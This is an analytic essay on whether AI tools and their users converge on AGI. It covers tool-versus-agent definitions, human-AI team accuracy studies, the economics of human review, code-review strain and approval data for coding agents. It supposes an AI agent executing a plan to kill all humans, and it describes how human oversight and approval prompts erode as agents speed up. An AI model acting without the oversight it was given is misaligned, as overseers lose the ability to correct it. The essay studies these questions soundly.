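# Whether AI tools and their human users inevitably converge on AGI

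## What tool AI, agents and AGI are, and what the convergence claim says

Tool AI produces information or proposals and leaves it to a person to decide and act. An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. The standard example is driving. Google Maps compares routes and shows the best one, which the driver can follow, adjust by changing the settings, or ignore, while a self-driving car works out a route and drives it.

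Some researchers and campaigners want developers to build powerful tools but hold off on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive work. Critics doubt that developers can choose one without the other. They argue that a person with a good enough tool already works as a generally intelligent system, and that tools will gain broader abilities and act more independently whatever their makers intend. The dispute matters in practice because a law that permits tools and forbids AGI needs a stable distinction between them.

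### Displaying an action and executing it

Holden Karnofsky gave the definition of tool AI that later writers still quote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the post on the web forum LessWrong to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of future AGI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent.

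On his account, both kinds of program start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed data set *D*. In symbols, *A* = argmax *P*(*a*, *D*), taken over the possible actions *a*. An agent then executes *A*. A tool summarises the calculation by telling its user what *A* is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. For a route finder, *P* is a score based on factors such as distance and likely traffic. Such a tool becomes an agent if its final instruction is changed from "show this" to "do this".

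Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, illustrated the difference with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A tool shows both plans to a person, who can reject the first. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out.

The definition of tool AI works only where programmers can separate calculating what to do from doing it. Karnofsky thought they could in most or all modern software, and he suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence itself has this structure. Today's language models fit it loosely, since they contain no explicit list of scored actions. But their output is still separate from action, because other software either shows it to a person or runs it as a command.

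Karnofsky also wrote that a tool needing more information would propose what data to collect and why, and that over time people could let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. This passage helps critics of the distinction between tools and agents, because the essay that introduced the distinction also describes how a series of individually sensible decisions could move a tool towards being an agent. But it doesn't show that the tool would fully become one, since he had in mind a slow, experimental process confined to one domain at a time.

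A month later, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) replied for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky had treated advice to humans as the natural form of software. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without a human's approval. A computer reallocates its memory, a car changes its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. People notice the small part of software that gives them a choice and overlook the rest. He added that AI programmers were generally keener to make self-driving cars possible than to "just" do Google Maps.

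He had a separate worry about the display step. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences. A person who cannot check a proposal makes the decision in name only. This is a serious concern about how safe a tool would be, and the remarks about memory and fuel are serious evidence about what people tend to build, but neither removes the difference between a tool, such as a map, and an agent, such as a self-driving car.

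In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern about AI risk, and that the tool-agent distinction might well be one of them. He changed his mind about what experts believed as he got to know the field better, but this does not affect the definition of tool AI.

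### Intelligence, generality and autonomy

Karnofsky's definition sets no limit on how clever a tool may be or how many subjects it may cover. Describing those differences takes more than one scale, and Anthony Aguirre uses three in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre, a physicist who also runs a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argues that governments should close off the path to AGI and encourage tools instead. His scales are intelligence, which is competence at cognitive tasks; generality, which is the breadth of tasks a system can do; and autonomy, which is how long and how freely it works without human input. He defines AGI as a system that is high on all three, and suggests reading the letters as "autonomous general intelligence".

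Full AGI, as he defines it, would have to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, learn new skills, and do both without help or oversight. As he says, no single human has that breadth.

In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), Aguirre placed some familiar systems on these scales. The first three rows below follow his placements, adjusted somewhat for improvements in chat assistants since then. The last row adds a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and corrects programs by itself.

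| System | Intelligence | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins | Beyond any human at its one task | Very low | Very low: scientists decide what to do with the prediction |
| Self-driving car | Competent at driving | Low | High within its task |
| Chat assistant | High but uneven | High | Low: it waits for the next request |
| Coding agent | High but uneven, strongest on code | Fairly high, since a general model does the work | Hours, and in favourable cases days |

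These placings are rough, because autonomy can require some generality. Aguirre says in the same interview that driving turned out to be a less narrow task than it looked, which is part of why self-driving cars took so long. A car driving itself on open roads has to handle a great variety of situations.

Coding agents are hard to classify. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants as examples of Tool AI, and an assistant that suggests lines to a programmer is clearly a tool. But the same model can also run in a harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns, and then it will edit files and run tests for hours before anyone checks its work. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd rates current systems as expert-level at coding tasks that take several hours, but finds that nearly anyone can outdo them at running a project longer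 than about two days.

At least one project has run well past that limit. According to an account quoted by Mo Putera, a team of agents built around the coding agent Claude Code finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens (small units of text). The conditions were unusually favourable, because Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, can catch a false step at once, and the plan closely followed a proof that Andrew Wiles had already found. Organising the redecoration of a bathroom, Todd's example of a job that defeats AI, has no such checker. The coding agent's place on the autonomy scale therefore depends a good deal on the job.

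Autonomy has its own scale because it makes a system harder to control. Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that autonomy is the ability to keep acting without human input, while control requires that input. A system that must keep returning for instructions can work only as fast as the person giving them. Without that limit, it can run many times faster, or in fifty copies at once, and people can't follow what it is doing.

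### A word with too many definitions

Other writers use "AGI" for quite different things. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, writing in 2026, calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept, meaning a range of related ideas rather than a single one. The fuzziness did little harm when every real system was far from all of them and the term marked a contrast with the narrow systems of the time, such as spam filters. (Toner dates the term to the early 2000s, while AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives 1997.) Today's best systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, because their abilities are jagged, far above human level at one task and far below it at the next. As a result, serious people have announced that AGI is here (in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026), while others still put it a decade or more away.

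Her examples of rival definitions differ on whether AGI must be autonomous, which is the point that matters for tools. OpenAI has described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy. Google DeepMind requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The researcher François Chollet requires efficient learning of new skills outside the training data. Definitions of other terms for advanced AI vary too. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, covers 101 definitions across 69 such terms.

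Because AGI has so many definitions, either side can win the argument by choosing one, without disputing any facts about the systems. If AGI must be autonomous, no tool can be an AGI, however capable it becomes. Neither can a person with a tool, because the person supplies the autonomy that the machine is supposed to have. If AGI instead means matching people at most cognitive tasks, a question-answering program that takes no actions could qualify, and "tools will become AGI" requires only that tools keep getting better across more subjects.

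It is more useful to use "AGI" only for the breadth and level of a system's abilities, and to treat autonomy as a separate question. Anyone who claims that tools will turn into AGI then has to specify whether the tools will get broader, act more on their own, or both. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, however, argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable milestone, and they expect AI's effects to come from its long diffusion through society (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). If they are right, "convergence on AGI" describes a direction of change, and it makes little sense to ask when AGI will arrive.

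### Two contrasts in one phrase

The phrase "tool AI versus AGI" makes the confusion worse because it mixes two distinctions, contrasting tools with highly general systems. Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on who acts, while whether it is narrow or general depends on how many kinds of task it can do. All four combinations exist: AlphaFold is a narrow tool, a self-driving car is a fairly narrow agent, and a chat assistant is a general tool, which a harness can turn into a general agent.

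In 2012, Karnofsky contrasted two ways of running an AGI. He thought a "tool-AGI" was possible and said it should be the default picture of how AGI would work. *Tool AI*, LessWrong's reference entry on the subject, still notes that the term generally refers to AGI. The newer contrast between tools and AGI comes from definitions like Aguirre's, which make autonomy part of AGI.

Aguirre's tools can also be general. In a later chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he allows systems that are "quite general and powerful", provided that people keep guaranteed control of them. He favours composites of many components, which he expects to be highly general and capable as a whole. A good enough composite would be an AGI under the Google DeepMind definition. He also counts some limited, controllable agents as tools, whereas Karnofsky's definition excludes them because they execute their plans. So when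 a critic says that Aguirre's tools would amount to AGI and he replies that they would not, they may be describing the same system under different definitions.

### Three claims that people run together

What the critics say divides into three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The equivalence claim is that a person and a capable AI tool together are already, in effect, a general intelligent system. The convergence claim is that continued development of AI tools will lead to AGI even if nobody aims at it. The stronger inevitability claim is that no feasible choice or policy would prevent that outcome.

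Equivalence can be true while convergence is false. Suppose a chemist with a chat assistant and a protein predictor can handle nearly any cognitive task. The tools might improve for decades at what they do well but stay bad at choosing problems and running long projects, so people would keep doing both. The tools alone would then never be a general intelligence, even though the chemist and tools together would be one throughout.

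AI tools may converge on AGI by default even if this can be prevented, and Aguirre holds roughly this view. He tells Clearer Thinking that market forces mostly push companies towards systems that combine generality, intelligence and autonomy. He also observes in *Keep the Future Human* that general AI had so far stayed tool-like largely because it was not competent enough for anyone to trust it with complex actions, which suggests that people would trust it with more of them as it became more competent. Yet he calls superhuman AGI "far from inevitable", because governments could cap the computation that goes into AI and make developers liable for harm.

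Arguments from commercial pressure alone therefore do not establish inevitability. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition favours agents, but he allows that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or stop their adoption. To get from lasting pressure to a certain outcome, a critic must also assume that no workable law could restrain that pressure, which is an assumption about politics.

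Inevitability implies convergence, since if no feasible choice prevents tools from leading to AGI, then continuing with tools leads there too. Neither claim implies equivalence, because tools could grow into AGI by 2040 even if no pairing of person and tool today counts as AGI. Proving or refuting the equivalence claim therefore gives no evidence about whether tools will lead to AGI.

Defenders of tool AI can accept the critics' claim that tools eventually lead to AGI and still object, because two paths to AGI may differ in how soon they get there and how much people can decide along the way. This is the appeal of scenarios built around powerful but controllable systems, like the tool pathway in the Foresight Institute's AI Pathways project. Aguirre leaves room for more sovereign machines one day, once people have the science and institutions to build them safely.

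## Whether a person using AI tools already amounts to a general intelligence

The argument for the equivalence claim begins with Karnofsky's distinction between a tool, which displays the best-scoring action *A*, and an agent, which executes it. Suppose a person always does what the tool recommends and then enters the results. The person and tool together take the same action as an agent running the same calculation, so they collect the same new data, and the tool's next recommendation matches the agent's next action, as it does at every later step. Someone who saw only the actions could tell the pair from the agent only because the pair is slower.

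*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that only estimates how probable an answer to a question is. The paper warns that a user could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and connecting the answers to software that carries them out. A person who followed the answers could replace that software. The paper divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and the pursuit of goals. A question-answering tool may have only intelligence, but a person who acts on its answers supplies the goals and the ability to act.

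The argument is valid, but it is about agency, not generality. A driver who follows Google Maps at every turn takes the same roads as a self-driving car with the same route finder, but the only skill the two share is choosing roads. For a person and a tool together to count as a general intelligence, one of them has to provide the breadth.

Nearly every adult can attempt most kinds of cognitive work without AI, though often badly, so a definition of general intelligence that requires only breadth would already include them. The equivalence claim becomes interesting if it means that AI tools raise people to a standard they could not reach alone, such as that of a competent professional, across most cognitive work. This is an empirical claim, and researchers have tested parts of it.

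### What the person can still change

The argument also depends on the word "always". A person who sometimes disobeys can change the outcome in four ways:

- delay, so that the data may be out of date by the time anyone acts
- veto, by refusing *A* and doing nothing
- correction, by picking an action that the tool ranked lower because its score *P* left out something the person cares about
- the choice of goal, which amounts to choosing *P* itself.

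Some defenders of AI tools care most about who chooses the goals. The forum essay *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI* advocates superhuman general intelligences that amplify human thinking and leave all volition to people. A person using such a system would be a very capable human agent.

A person who chooses the goal can still leave a great deal undecided. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of oracles, which are systems that answer a caller's queries. A plain oracle returns a response, while an agentic one may first break the goal into parts, put intermediate queries to itself, revise its plan and decide when to stop. The caller receives a response either way. Someone who asks an agentic oracle for a plan to open a restaurant has picked the goal and can approve the result, but the software has made most of the choices in between. The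 number of times a person clicks "approve" is therefore a poor measure of how much the person decided.

A veto matters even while nobody uses it. Take Armstrong's AI, which might propose either curing all diseases or killing all humans. As long as its top-ranked plans are good, a conscientious person who follows them behaves exactly like the agent. The difference appears on the day a terrible plan comes first. Behavioural equivalence describes what the pair has done so far, and the case for keeping a person involved is about what the pair would do then. (Whether the person is still reading the plans by that time is a separate problem.)

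### Agents can use the same tools

In *Why agents are powerful*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2022) argued that AI agents would eventually outcompete people with AI tools. One reader was not convinced that a human with a tool fell short of an AGI. The reader asked whether a person would be a superhuman intelligence if a tool AI were connected directly to their brain as an extension of their own intelligence. The reader granted that speed would differ, and suggested that people might use tool AI to upload their minds and enhance themselves that way.

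Kokotajlo agreed that tools can enhance people but argued that AIs can use tools too, and by default will. If developers keep improving both tools and agents, someone will give the agents the latest tools, and the result will be more powerful than even an upgraded human. He compared people to horses, which breeders and farriers improved before cars replaced them anyway. He did not call this outcome certain, since a regulation might let humans use the tools but keep agents from using them.

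The reply doesn't refute the reader's claim, since a person with a tool could qualify as a general intelligence and still be outperformed by a machine using the same tool on its own. But it shifts the comparison to agents that have the same tools, and people keep up with those only if they contribute something the agents lack. A second forum essay, *LLMs as a planning overhang*, makes this point about planning. An early agent might have little idea how to get things done in the world, but if good planning and forecasting models already exist, it can query them, get the same plans a person would, and become much more effective.

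The brain implant also removes the steps that give real users trouble today: describing the problem to the tool, reading its output, and judging whether to believe it.

### When a person's corrections stop helping

Simple arithmetic shows how judging the tool's answers can go wrong. Suppose that a tool gives the right answer with probability *t*. A person reviews every answer, fixes a wrong one with probability *c*, and spoils a right one with probability *q*. The pair ends up right if the tool was right and the person left its answer alone, or if the tool was wrong and the person fixed it:

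team accuracy = *t*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *t*)*c*

Let *c* be 0.5 and *q* be 0.1, so that the reviewer catches half of the errors and spoils one right answer in ten.

| Tool's accuracy alone | Errors fixed, per 100 answers | Right answers spoiled, per 100 answers | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 6 | 74% |
| 83.3% | 8.3 | 8.3 | 83.3% |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 86% |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 90% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a better tool leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. The gains and losses balance when (1 − *t*)*c* = *tq*, so *t* = *c*/(*c* + *q*), or about 0.83 here. Beyond that point, the team keeps improving as the tool improves, but the tool would do better alone. Gwern describes the same crossover, where people in the loop spoil more than they correct, and gives computer-assisted chess as an example.

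More discerning reviewers stay useful for longer. If *q* falls to 0.01, the balance point rises to 0.98. But reviewers have to be much more accurate as the tool improves. To improve on a tool that is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its errors must spoil fewer than about one right answer in 200. *c* probably falls as well, because the errors that a very good tool still makes tend to be hard to catch.

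The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but sometimes one does more damage than another. With the 90% tool, the reviewer fixes five answers and spoils nine. The review is still worthwhile if the average error it removes does more than 1.8 times as much damage as the average error it adds. For example, a reviewer who would stop the plan to kill all humans is worth having even if they spoil many route suggestions.

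### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It expressed the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

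On average, people with AI outperformed people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64, but did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Much as in the worked example, the result depended on which was better. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the set-up was close to the reviewer's.

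One of the experiments shows how much the result depends on the person checking the AI's answers. It used the same interface for several tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in two of them. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they spoiled four more of its answers per hundred than they fixed. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have fixed at least 17 of its 27 errors per hundred answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

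Most of the AI in that analysis was older software built for one kind of decision, so the analysis is weak evidence about general tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore had AI agents find, read and extract data from experiments on generative AI, and repeat the process as new papers appear. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations trailed the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 excluding outliers.

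The pattern therefore held as tools changed from narrow to general, but the evidence has limits. The new analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. They treat this finding as exploratory, but it seems plausible, because a person who does only the parts people do better has fewer chances to make the other parts worse.

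Medicine has some particularly wide gaps between what AI achieves alone and what people achieve using it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic-reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access did not act like the obedient person in the equivalence argument, and they scored about 16 points lower than they would have by copying out the model's answers.

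Members of the public lost far more of the models' accuracy. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a web search or their own knowledge. When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

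The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out information. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with a message containing only part of the necessary information. People's final answers then included a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The formula for team accuracy takes *t* as given, but people here lowered it by the way they asked, before they had any answers to review. GPT-4o and the other two models date from 2024, and a newer model that asked better questions might recover some of this loss.

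Some pairs of a person and an AI do outperform either one alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. A conventional optimisation program made a recommendation, which went to a person, to a language model, or to a language model whose proposal a person then reviewed. The reviewed version scored about 10% higher than the better of the other two. The study tested only three variants of one kind of task, but it shows that human review can still improve on a language model's answer.

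### Novices with AI in a laboratory

These experiments leave out a kind of teamwork that would favour the equivalence claim. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2024 analysis could not cover tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help. Laboratory biology looks like one of these, because a language model has knowledge that an untrained person lacks but needs someone to carry out the physical work.

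*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared people working with and without AI tools. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on a series of tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the objectives but had no protocols, and they had to work out which materials to use. Half had the internet with AI blocked, and the other half had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using language models.

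The main measure was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. AI also seemed to help modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. These figures make a small benefit likely, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models made novices as capable as biologists.

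The novices had trouble getting good advice and recognising bad advice. For the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences and suggested wrong materials, and people without training may not know enough to notice. Novices who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because watching someone handle a flask teaches more than reading about it.

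Results were very different on questions that people can answer at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to models of about the same generation were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question on the multiple-choice tests. The study had just 57 participants, but the effect was large. As in the medical experiments, the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

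Choosing the right pieces of DNA is cognitive work, and the novices with AI requested correct materials no more often than those without it, so this part of the laboratory result counts against the equivalence claim. A defender of the claim can fairly set aside the parts that depended on manual skill, such as pipetting, because AGI is about cognitive work. The trial is also weak evidence about today's models, which are more than a year newer, and about people with more practice in using them.

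### Which version of the claim survives

The behavioural version of the claim holds if the person can describe each situation accurately and carry out each step. A person who can do this and always follows the tool's advice forms an agent with the tool that is as general as the advice. The pair will behave the same way whether or not the software is called a tool.

Current AI tools do not enable everyone to perform like a general expert. Patients describing their symptoms do not reach that level, and neither do novices in a laboratory, at least with the models of 2025. On many written problems, however, an untrained person with a strong model can match or beat unaided specialists. In these cases, the expertise is mostly the model's, and the person often loses some of it in passing it on.

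This makes it hard for every part of the equivalence claim to be true at once. When the tool is more capable than the person, people get closest to its full ability by deferring to it, but this also makes the pair most like an autonomous agent. People who often override the tool stay in charge but usually do worse than the tool alone. A pair can be human-directed and still outperform both the person and the tool where the person has knowledge that the tool lacks, as with the bird pictures and the stock orders. Such a pair is a general intelligence in the sense that the person already was one and now has better tools.

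## How speed and cost push people out of the loop

The formula for team accuracy leaves out time and money. A person may improve on a tool's answers and still be too slow or too expensive to keep in the loop. Gwern bases his economic argument against tool AI on this point. He argues that people rarely want advice for its own sake. They open Google Maps to get somewhere, and a tip about which stock to hold for the next few microseconds is useless to a person because they can't read it in time. An agent delivers the result directly, so he expects people to prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse.

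### How a slow step holds back a fast one

Gwern's argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Let *p* be the share of the working time that AI takes over, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up that share. The rest of the work takes as long as before, so:

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a task takes ten hours, including two for a person to review the work. AI takes over the other eight, so *p* is 0.8. If it works 100 times as fast as people did, it finishes its part in about five minutes, and the whole task takes 2.08 hours, a speedup of about 4.8 times. An even faster AI hardly helps, because the two hours of review remain and the speedup can never exceed 5 times. If the firm drops the review, the task takes about five minutes, which is 125 times as fast as the original ten hours.

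| AI's speed on its part | Total time with review | Review's share of that time | Speed-up with review | Speed-up without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 10 hours | 20% | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 2.8 hours | 71% | 3.6 | 12.5 |
| 100 times | 2.08 hours | 96% | 4.8 | 125 |
| 1,000 times | 2.008 hours | 99.6% | 4.98 | 1,250 |

Dropping the review saves two hours out of ten in the first row and makes the process 26 times as fast in the third. The reviewer works at the same pace throughout, but every improvement in the AI increases the gain from dropping the review.

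Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, which would cripple it against rivals without an overseer. He thinks this helps explain the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital, because high-frequency trading firms can't keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. That makes it hard for anyone to find and fix a malfunction before the losses mount.

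The law describes how long a single task takes. A firm that cares more about total output can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, if it is willing to pay them. The example also assumes the review takes two hours, but AI might shorten it by explaining its work or lengthen it by producing more to check.

### When a review pays for itself

A review also prevents losses. Leaving aside any right answers that the reviewer spoils, it is worth doing if:

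error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of the review

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and each error would cost the firm $100,000. If the AI makes an error in 1% of tasks, reviewing a task is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $100,000, or $600. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the same review is worth $60. If a review takes two hours and costs $200, the firm should pay for it at the higher error rate but not at the lower one. The review is worth exactly what it costs when the AI makes an error in about one of every 300 tasks.

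So a better AI weakens the case for review even where speed doesn't matter, because the reviewer costs the same and finds fewer errors. But the loss per error may rise, because people tend to give more important jobs to systems they trust. If the error rate falls tenfold while that loss rises tenfold, the review is worth $600 again. Where delay is expensive, as in trading, its cost belongs on the right-hand side with the reviewer's pay.

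When a firm decides whether to review, it counts only the part of the loss that it bears. If customers or strangers bear 90% of the $100,000, a review at the 1% error rate is worth only $60 to the firm, although it is worth $600 to everyone together. A liability rule that makes the firm pay for all the harm would restore the incentive to review. A regulator can also fine firms for skipping a review, or require one even if the firm would lose money on it.

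Such rules already protect some human work. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that even people who expect AI to replace office workers quickly think humans will still need to verify its work in law, medicine and finance, and that regulations protecting licensed professionals will slow full automation. But top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour. A two-hour review would then cost more than $2,000, which is too much to pay to avoid a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss, since the expected loss is only $1,000. High fees therefore give clients a reason to look for ways around expert review, even though the risk of large losses is a reason to keep it.

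### Computer-assisted chess

Chess is an early case of people leaving the loop one task at a time. In "advanced chess", players may consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, people handed over most of the play but still contributed a good deal by choosing among moves the engines suggested. The people who did this well were not even grandmasters.

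Gwern writes that around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, including errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People's contribution then shrank mostly to preparing the engines' opening moves. Gwern is arguing for a position and gives only a sketch, without match statistics, so the account is better evidence for the order of these changes than for their timing or size.

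The order does fit the formula for team accuracy. The job people kept, preparing openings, is done before the game, when no clock is running, so a person's slowness does no harm.

People are also unusually easy to remove from chess, since every game has an undisputed result and a lost game injures nobody. The economic pressure that Gwern describes made chess engines autonomous enough to play without human help, but it did not make them more general.

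### When programmers produce more than reviewers can read

Software companies now face the problem in the ten-hour example. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

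The company's average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Total pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
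| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. As Amdahl's law would suggest, the company got faster by routing work around its reviewers, not by speeding them up.

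The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. The company also offered unusually favourable conditions for AI, including no limit on spending on coding tools, so they regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

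Reviewers at a much larger company report similar strain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a multinational software company. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Asked about reviews that were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said these had become more common and 19% said less common.

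Most of these developers already used AI to help them review, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

Some organisations have adopted opposite rules on human review of code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction from the company StrongDM that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Debian, which produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, have guidelines that require a human to review every change.

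If people still handle the slow steps, a large increase in coding should produce a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Adopting the full range of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (recorded changes to code) by 180%. The number of projects each developer worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases rose by only 30%.

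Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other. Zero means that production needs the two in fixed proportions, and at any value below 1, an unlimited supply of one input can raise output only so far. For an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights on AI's output *X* and human effort *H*, the standard equation is:

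output = (0.5*X*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. If *X* then grows without limit while *H* stays at 1, output rises to about 1.26. In this simple case, an unlimited amount of code would add only about 26% to what the company finishes.

A firm that could automate the human stages would therefore gain a great deal, as Gwern argues. But approving code is only one of those stages. Somebody also has to launch the product, and other people have to want it. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found an increase in new apps but no increase in total use, and removing the code reviewers would not have attracted users to those apps.

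### Users who stop approving each step

Coding agents can prompt the user for approval before running a command, so their makers can measure how often people approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that the company's own agent, Claude Code, was working on its own for longer. Digital Watch's summary of the results, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, reports that experienced users shifted towards approving actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each action to watching for trouble, which saves time but works only if they notice it soon enough.

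Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of the prompts. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also tested what people do when a command is harmful.

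In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project, and partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and people caught only six of the 116 it missed.

A review is worth much less at these catch rates. With a 1% error rate and a $100,000 loss per error, a review that catches 13.6% of errors is worth $136, compared with $600 in the earlier example. If the automatic checker goes first and a person adds six catches in 1,053, the person's review is worth about $6. A click takes only seconds, so even that might be worthwhile if one command in 100 were really so dangerous, but the true share is probably far lower.

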